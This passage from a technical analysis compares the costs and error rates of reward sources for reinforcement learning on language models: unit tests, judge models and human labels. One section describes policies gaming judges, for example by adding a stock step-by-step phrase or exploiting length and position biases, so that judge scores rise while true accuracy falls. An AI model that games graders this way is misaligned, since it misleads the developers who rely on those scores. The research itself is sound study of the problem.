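where a is the share of wrong answers accepted and b is the share of right answers rejected. If a is 10% and b is 20%, an accepted answer gets 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. Right answers then average exactly 1 and wrong answers exactly 0. The adjustment makes the average correct, but it also magnifies the random variation, so the developer still needs the extra samples.

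The forward correction needs only b. It gives accepted answers a weight of b and rejected answers a weight of b − 1, or 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. Right answers get an average weight of 0 and wrong answers get −0.7, so on average training moves the policy away from wrong answers. The method is more stable when error rates are high because it doesn't divide by a small number.

The backward correction would have no effect if it were applied before GRPO compares the scores, because it only shifts and stretches them, and GRPO undoes both changes when it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Cai and colleagues therefore feed the corrected values directly into the update.

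The share of right answers that the rules reject, b, can be estimated during training by sending a random sample of rejected answers to the small judge from *TinyV*. Suppose the rules accept 300 answers and reject 700, and the judge accepts 14 of 70 sampled rejections. At that rate, about 140 of the 700 rejected answers are right. If the 300 accepted answers are also right, b is about 140/440, or 32%.

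The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks.

| Policy | Untrained | Rules | Judge model alone | Rules, with rejections rechecked | Rechecked, with forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

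For all four policies, training with the judge model alone gave worse results than training with the rules, and it left the Llama model worse than before training. Rechecking rejected answers without the forward correction helped only one of the four, which is a reason to be cautious about adding a small judge even when it costs almost nothing. With the correction, all four policies scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than with the rules alone.

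Some of that gain may have another cause, because the corrected runs also skip GRPO's usual step of comparing scores within the group. In another test, the errors depended on the format of the answer, and the same answer always got the same verdict. The model trained without correction scored 17.6, below the untrained model's 20.3, although J was positive for every format. The forward correction raised the result to 31.9, even though it can't identify which individual scores are wrong.

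Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on their own data, using the true error rates. With half of the references wrong, it did little better than ordinary GRPO, and on the database questions it remained 5.1% to 16.3% behind training on corrected data. A single error rate for the whole dataset can't be used to tell which questions have the wrong reference, so the correction gives those questions the same weights as the rest.

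### Errors that the policy can exploit

Errors that always favour the same answers don't average out, but they don't always ruin training. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 MBPP problems with two sets of tests. The original set had about three tests per problem, and the other had about 105 automatically generated tests per problem.

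The original tests accepted enough faulty programs to inflate the training reward by 8.37 points. But on new problems, the policy trained with them finished only 0.20 points behind the other policy, and a gap of more than 0.75 points is unlikely. Zhang also found that about 48% of the 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the larger set of tests contained real bugs, while most of the rest failed because of flaws in those tests.

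Weak tests do less harm than a wrong reference because they usually still accept correct programs. J falls but stays positive, so the reward still favors correct code. Zhang also found no sign that the policy was learning to exploit the weak tests. The share of rewarded mistakes didn't grow over 400 steps, and the model already made the same mistakes before training.

Larger models or longer runs may behave differently, and Zhang makes no claim about them. Zhang describes arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which systematically accepting wrong answers led to anything from a low plateau to complete collapse, depending on the pattern of the errors rather than their overall rate.

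A developer can look for weak tests before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the model before training and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. The counts closely predicted which problems would later earn the model rewards for faulty programs. For 250 problems, this takes 4,000 rollouts, which cost $4 at a tenth of a cent each. The developer needs the larger set for this check, but could then use it during training only on the problems with weak tests, much as RLTHF sends only the hardest preference pairs to people.

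A policy can exploit judge models more easily, because their mistakes often depend on features that are easy to add to an answer. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured how susceptible judges were to 12 biases, such as favouring an answer for its length or position. The overall susceptibility rate was 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 22.2% for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B's rate was 41.2% for length and 45.8% for position. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which judges accepted 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers that began with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step.

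Suppose a policy is right half the time, and the accurate judge from the first example normally has a 5% error rate but accepts half of all wrong answers that open with such a phrase. The policy's average score is 0.50 without the phrase and 0.725 with it. Adding a phrase is much easier than learning to solve more problems, so training will probably make it common. J then falls from 0.90 to 0.45. With two-cent rollouts, the cost of learning as much as from one error-free sample rises from 3.7 cents to 11.8, even though the judge's price is still one cent.

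Something similar may have happened when Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with judge models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's scores kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score ended at 0.869, close to the 0.884 achieved with real tests. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the passes, but the smaller one mistook more failures for passes. The researchers did only one training run with each judge and didn't identify what the policy was exploiting.

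An error rate measured before training can therefore be out of date by the time training ends. It may also be a poor guide from the start. In the HealthBench runs, Plesner and colleagues found that the judge with the highest agreement didn't always produce the best policy.

### Measuring the errors with human labels

To use any of these formulas, a developer needs to know how often the judge is wrong, which usually means paying people to label a sample of answers. At $1 per label, 200 labels cost $200 and measure a 20% error rate to within about six percentage points either way, which is enough to tell the two judges in the first example apart. The developer should label several answers to the same task, because a judge that is wrong about all of them has a persistent error that extra rollouts won't fix.

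Measuring how good the policy itself has become can take many more labels. A developer can reduce the number by having a judge grade a large set of answers and using a smaller human-labelled set to correct the judge's average error. Zhang reports that Dorner and colleagues proved in 2024 that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can't reduce the number of human labels by more than half, whatever method the developer uses to correct its bias. An evaluation that would need 1,000 human labels without a judge still needs at least 500 with such a judge, so at $1 per label the judge saves at most $500.

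The limit applies to evaluation, not training. An evaluation has to estimate the policy's accuracy precisely, but training scores only have to rank better answers above worse ones often enough for the policy to improve. A judge no stronger than the policy can sometimes provide such scores, although the developer may still need human labels to check whether the policy improved.

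## Which source of reward is cheapest once everything is counted?

A program check has the lowest price per score, but it is often used in an expensive training run. In the worked examples below, the lowest total cost comes from having a model label pairs of short chat answers. The maths run with program checks costs hundreds of times as much because its policy generates far more text. All the examples are hypothetical and assume that generating a million tokens costs $1.

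### Chat pairs and maths problems

Suppose a developer has 10,000 chat prompts and generates two 500-token answers to each. The 10 million tokens cost $10. If a model picks the better answer at one cent per pair, the labels add $100. If people pick it at $1 to $10 per pair, the labels add $10,000 to $100,000.

Another developer has 10,000 maths prompts and generates 16 rollouts of 10,000 tokens for each. One pass through the prompts produces 1.6 billion tokens and costs $1,600, so ten passes cost $16,000. Checking the 1.6 million answers from all ten passes adds about $16.

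The maths run costs about 145 times as much as the AI-labelled chat pairs, almost entirely because it involves more text. Its total falls within the range for human-labelled pairs. On the same rollouts, a program check is by far the cheapest. Scoring one pass of the maths run would cost $1.60 with a program, $72 with Gemma 4 26B at its HealthBench price, $21,300 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $160,000 with people at $1 per answer.

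### Adding rubrics, coding agents and policy updates

In the rubric example, the policy writes eight 1,000-token answers to each of 10,000 medical questions. A model drafts the rubrics at two cents each, or clinicians write them at $29.50 each.

In the coding example, an agent makes 16 attempts at each of 1,000 repository tasks and writes 100,000 tokens per attempt, for a total of 1.6 billion tokens, the same as one maths pass. Each attempt uses a four-core container for 20 minutes. The tasks cost $19.66 each if software builds them, or $500 each if a vendor makes them to order.

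Policy updates also cost money. Thinking Machines charges $1 per million output tokens for its model Inkling 2 Small, the same price assumed here. Training the model costs $1.50 per million tokens, but the coding agent needs the version that accepts more than 64,000 tokens of context, which costs $3 per million to train.

| Example | Generation | Updates | Scoring and containers | Preparation | Total |
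|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat pairs, AI labels | $10 | $15 | $100 | – | $125 |
| Chat pairs, human labels | $10 | $15 | $10,000–$100,000 | – | $10,025–$100,025 |
| Maths, one pass | $1,600 | $2,400 | $2 | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| Maths, ten passes | $16,000 | $24,000 | $16 | $4,000 | $44,000 |
| Rubrics by a model, Gemma 4 26B as judge | $80 | $120 | $36 | $200 | $436 |
| Rubrics by a model, Opus 4.6 as judge | $80 | $120 | $10,700 | $200 | $11,100 |
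| Rubrics by clinicians, Gemma 4 26B as judge | $80 | $120 | $36 | $295,000 | $295,000 |
| Coding, machine-built tasks | $2,800 | $4,800 | $850 | $19,700 | $28,100 |
| Coding, tasks made to order | $2,800 | $4,800 | $850 | $500,000 | $508,000 |

The $4,000 for maths pays for testing the problems before training, assuming the developer tries 40,000 candidates ten times each and keeps a quarter of them. The chat prompts are free in this example, on the assumption that the developer already has them from users.

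With updates and preparation included, ten maths passes cost about 350 times as much as the AI-labelled chat pairs. The updates alone cost more than the generation. Thinking Machines also charges the training price when a training job runs text through a model without updating it. If the developer got the reference model's probabilities this way, the ten maths passes would cost another $24,000.

The coding agent's generation bill includes $1,200 for reading. The model needs the whole session so far before each command, so it reads about 2.45 million tokens in total if the session grows evenly to 100,000 tokens over 50 turns. Thinking Machines charges $0.03 per million tokens for recently processed text it has stored, and $0.30 for other input. Without the discount, reading would cost $11,800, more than everything else in the run except preparation.

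These totals assume the scores are correct. If the maths checker flipped a tenth of its scores at random, training would take about 1.6 times as many rollouts. Over ten passes, this would add about $22,500 to the cost of generation and updates, which is 1,400 times the cost of the checks.

### When scoring costs more than generation

Scoring an answer costs more than generating it when

**c > L·p**

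where c is the price of the score, L the number of tokens in the answer and p the price per token. Dividing both sides by p gives the answer length at which the two costs are equal. At $1 per million tokens, a 10,000-token answer costs one cent, so scoring is the larger cost if it exceeds one cent per rollout.

| Source of the score | Price per answer | Answer length at which generation costs the same |
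|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | $0.00001 | 10 tokens |
| GPT oss 20B, with a rubric | $0.00008 | 80 tokens |
| Ten seconds of unit tests | $0.00011 | 110 tokens |
| Gemma 4 26B, with a rubric | $0.00045 | 450 tokens |
| GPT-4o, one rating | $0.0029 | 2,900 tokens |
| AI preference label, one cent per pair | $0.005 | 5,000 tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.6, one criterion per call | $0.133 | 133,000 tokens |
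| Human preference label, $1 per pair | $0.50 | 500,000 tokens |

For the 10,000-token maths answer, Opus costs 13 times as much as generation, and Gemma 4 26B costs less than a twentieth as much.

The table uses a fixed price per verdict, which is reasonable if the judge sees only a short final answer, however long the policy reasoned first. If the judge also reads the reasoning, the price rises with the length of what the policy writes. At 11.6 calls per answer and $5 per million input tokens, judging with Opus adds $58 for every million tokens the policy writes, while generating them costs $1. Judging therefore remains the larger cost even for long answers. At 4.3 calls per answer and roughly eight cents per million tokens, Gemma 4 26B adds about 34 cents per million, or about a third of a cent for a 10,000-token answer that costs one cent to generate.

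The same method works for preparation. A task that costs F to prepare costs more than the rollouts it produces when

**F > G·K·L·p**

where G is the group size and K the number of times training uses the task. For ten passes with 16 rollouts at one cent each, the limit is $1.60. A contest problem that costs 40 cents to test is well below this, but a clinician's rubric would be far above it.

### Which assumptions change the order

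For each pair of costs, the table shows how much one assumption would have to change, with the others unchanged, to reverse which is cheaper. The maths comparisons leave out updates and preparation, and the judge prices are fixed.

| Starting result | What reverses it |
|---|---|
| Ten maths passes ($16,000) cost more than human-labelled chat pairs at $1 ($10,010) | Groups of 10 or fewer, six passes or fewer, answers under about 6,250 tokens, or a token price below about $0.62 per million |
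| Ten maths passes cost less than human-labelled chat pairs at $10 ($100,010) | Answers over about 62,500 tokens, or a token price above about $6.25 per million |
| One maths pass ($1,600) costs more than AI-labelled chat pairs ($110) | Answers under about 690 tokens |
| Gemma 4 26B costs less than generating the medical answers | Answers under 450 tokens, or a token price below $0.45 per million |
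| Opus 4.6 costs more than generating the medical answers | A token price above $133 per million |
| Building the coding tasks by machine costs more than running and training on them | Three passes or more |
| Buying coding tasks at $500 costs more than running and training on them | Sixty passes or more |

The first result depends on the group size and on which costs are counted. A developer who uses groups of eight instead of 16 pays $8,000 for ten maths passes, less than for the human labels. Counting the updates, however, makes the maths run more expensive. With preparation included as well, it costs as much as human-labelled pairs at $4.40 each.

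The comparison between Opus and generation is much harder to reverse. The most expensive model on Thinking Machines' list, Kimi-K3.1-Pro, costs $25 per million output tokens and $32 per million for training. Generating and training on a 1,000-token answer would then cost 5.7 cents, still less than half of Opus's 13.3. Opus would cost less, about four cents, if it judged three criteria per call, but this can reduce accuracy. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), which tested judges on research and coding agents, found a trade-off between efficiency and accuracy when a judge handled several criteria at once. A majority vote over repeated verdicts improved reliability, but each extra vote helped less.

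Group size matters most when a judge compares answers in pairs, because going from two answers to 16 raises the number of possible pairs from one to 120. If the chat developer generated 16 answers per prompt and paid one cent per pair to label them all, generation would cost $80 and the labels $12,000. Scoring each answer separately avoids this, since the number of scores grows only in proportion to the number of answers.

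Developers don't fully control answer length. By the end of Plesner and colleagues' legal and financial runs, 35% to 96% of answers hit the 5,000-token limit. A higher limit might have made both generation and judging more expensive, so the safest budget assumes answers of the maximum length.

### Commercial price lists

OpenAI bills training time and judge tokens separately, so its customers can compare the two. In OpenAI's example, a job with four billable hours of training costs $400. If that job scored 20,000 answers, single ratings from GPT-4o would add $58 at the price from the earlier medical experiments. Rubric grading with GPT-5.5 would add about $2,000 at its HealthBench price.

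Slow checks also add to the bill when training time costs $100 per hour. Unit tests that delay each of 100 training steps by ten seconds would add $28. A judge that delays each step by 100 seconds would add $278, before the charge for its tokens.

A customer can combine program checks with a judge model's ratings. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a string check tests whether the answer to a security question is right, GPT-4o rates the explanation, and each score counts for half the reward. Only the GPT-4o rating adds a token charge. The service records training time and judge tokens while a job runs, so a customer can stop a run that is becoming too expensive.

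This price list will soon be mostly of historical interest. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, since July 2, 2026, only customers who have used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days can create fine-tuning jobs. OpenAI plans to shut down o4-mini, the only model the guide lists for reinforcement fine-tuning, on October 23, 2026, more than two months before the company stops accepting new jobs. The fine-tuned version is on the same shutdown list, so a customer may have only a short time to use a newly trained model.

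Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a similar service through its Bedrock platform. Customers can write their own scoring code, which runs on AWS Lambda, or give instructions to a judge model. In February 2026, AWS extended the service to open-weight models, including GPT-OSS and Qwen (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs*, 2026).

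The cost of the same maths pass at Thinking Machines depends heavily on which model is used as the policy. The company also charges for storing saved versions of a model.

| Policy | Generation | Updates | Total for one maths pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | $720 | $634 | $1,354 |
| Qwen3-8B | $960 | $704 | $1,664 |
| Inkling 2 Small | $1,600 | $2,400 | $4,000 |
| GLM-5.3 | $19,440 | $23,328 | $42,768 |
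| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | $40,000 | $51,200 | $91,200 |

The most expensive pass costs 67 times as much as the cheapest, while the program checks cost $1.60 in every row. The actual gap may be larger or smaller because models write answers of different lengths.

### Comparisons at the same cost or the same result

The cheaper source of reward isn't always better value. Chat pairs can teach a model which of two answers people prefer, and a maths run can teach it to solve harder problems, so spending another $16,000 on chat labels wouldn't replace the maths run. A fair comparison would train for the same skill with each source and hold either the total cost or the result fixed. Published comparisons usually meet only some of these conditions.

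Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, come close to counting every cost for program checks. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to write plans for formal problems, such as stacking blocks or loading a ferry. They used ordinary fine-tuning to teach it to copy plans from a conventional planning program. Three passes over the training data took about 54 hours on one GPU, after which 82.9% of the model's plans were valid.

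The alternative began with one pass of ordinary fine-tuning on plans in a more compact format, which brought the model to 51.9%. The model then wrote three plans per problem, and a checking program scored them. A plan that reached the goal scored 1, an executable plan that didn't reach it scored 0.1, and a plan that attempted an impossible action scored −0.1. After half a pass of reinforcement learning, 80.1% of the plans were valid.

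This took fewer passes but more GPU time, because each reinforcement learning pass took about five times as long as a supervised one and used two GPUs instead of one. Reaching 80.1% therefore took roughly 76 to 103 GPU-hours, depending on which supervised pass the factor of five refers to. Ordinary fine-tuning took 54 GPU-hours and gave a slightly better result.

GPU-hours leave out one saving from the reinforcement learning stage, which doesn't need a finished plan for each problem. Checking a plan takes much less computing than finding one, so Belcamino and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning could become cheaper on larger sets of problems. They didn't measure how much money or GPU time the original plans took. They ran each setting only once, and none of the models produced a valid plan for either of two unfamiliar kinds of problem.

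AI preference labels also have a simple competitor, which is to have the stronger model write the answers. In 2024, Sharma, Keh and colleagues, in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, compared the two approaches on the same prompts:

- For AI feedback, they fine-tuned a model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then used GPT-4's preferences on the other 90% for Direct Preference Optimization.
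- For direct imitation, they fine-tuned the model on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

Imitation matched or beat AI feedback for every base model tested, even though GPT-4 both supplied the preferences and graded the results. When the first training stage also used GPT-4's answers, AI feedback added little improvement.

The team used the same prompts for both approaches without matching their costs, though the costs can be about the same. For a 100-token prompt and 500-token answers, at the GPT-4 prices that Lee and colleagues used, a comparison (reading the prompt and two answers) costs 3.3 cents, the same as a demonstration (reading the prompt and writing one answer). Repeating the comparison with the answers in the opposite order brings its cost to 6.6 cents. Sharma and colleagues point out that a model's comparison can cost more than its demonstration because the model has more text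 to read. Their result doesn't apply to human labels, since people usually find it much easier to choose between answers than to write one.

Plesner and colleagues compared judge models in an otherwise fixed training set-up. If their published figures for GPU time are node-hours, the largest HealthBench run costs $427 with Gemma 4 26B as the judge and $392, or 8% less, with GPT oss 20B. Across the medical, legal and financial tests, the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy was often GPT oss 20B. Choosing judges by that rule achieved 82% of the available improvement on average, compared with 95% for Gemma.

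### What published costs leave out

Most published figures cover one successful run. The experiments by Plesner and colleagues show how much a project may spend beyond that run. The estimates below assume a price of $2 per GPU-hour and treat the reported hours as node-hours.

| Cost outside the $427 run | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Calls to screen 52 candidate judges | about $15 |
| Completed training runs on medical, legal and financial tasks, 924 node-hours | $14,800 |
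| Other training time, including failed and repeated runs, 491 node-hours | $7,900 |
| Grading one finished policy on 140 medical tasks with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 | $33 |
| Replacing the rubrics for 3,600 medical training tasks, at $29.50 each | $106,000 |

Much of the $22,700 spent on training time went to comparing judges, because screening them was cheap but choosing between them took full training runs. The $43 judging bill for a single run doesn't include these costs.

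Evaluation can also be expensive. Plesner and colleagues tested their policies every five steps. If a developer used Opus and GPT-5.5 to grade each of 20 tests, the grading would cost about $650, more than the $384 of GPU time.

The donated rubrics are worth the most. Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria before this project began, so the team didn't have to pay for their time. At the price of the clinical-note rubrics, replacing the training set would cost about 250 times as much as the $427 run. Rubrics for the project's 225 legal training tasks would cost another $40,000 at the rate legal experts earned for *LexRubric*.

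Another developer can reuse the HealthBench rubrics and start with Gemma 4 26B, so $427 may be a fair estimate for repeating the medical run. It would be far too low for a new subject without rubrics or a tested judge. The medical tasks account for about $9,000 of the $14,800 spent on completed runs. With the rubrics included, repeating the medical part of the project from the beginning would cost about $115,000, plus the cost of failed runs, judge calls and staff.
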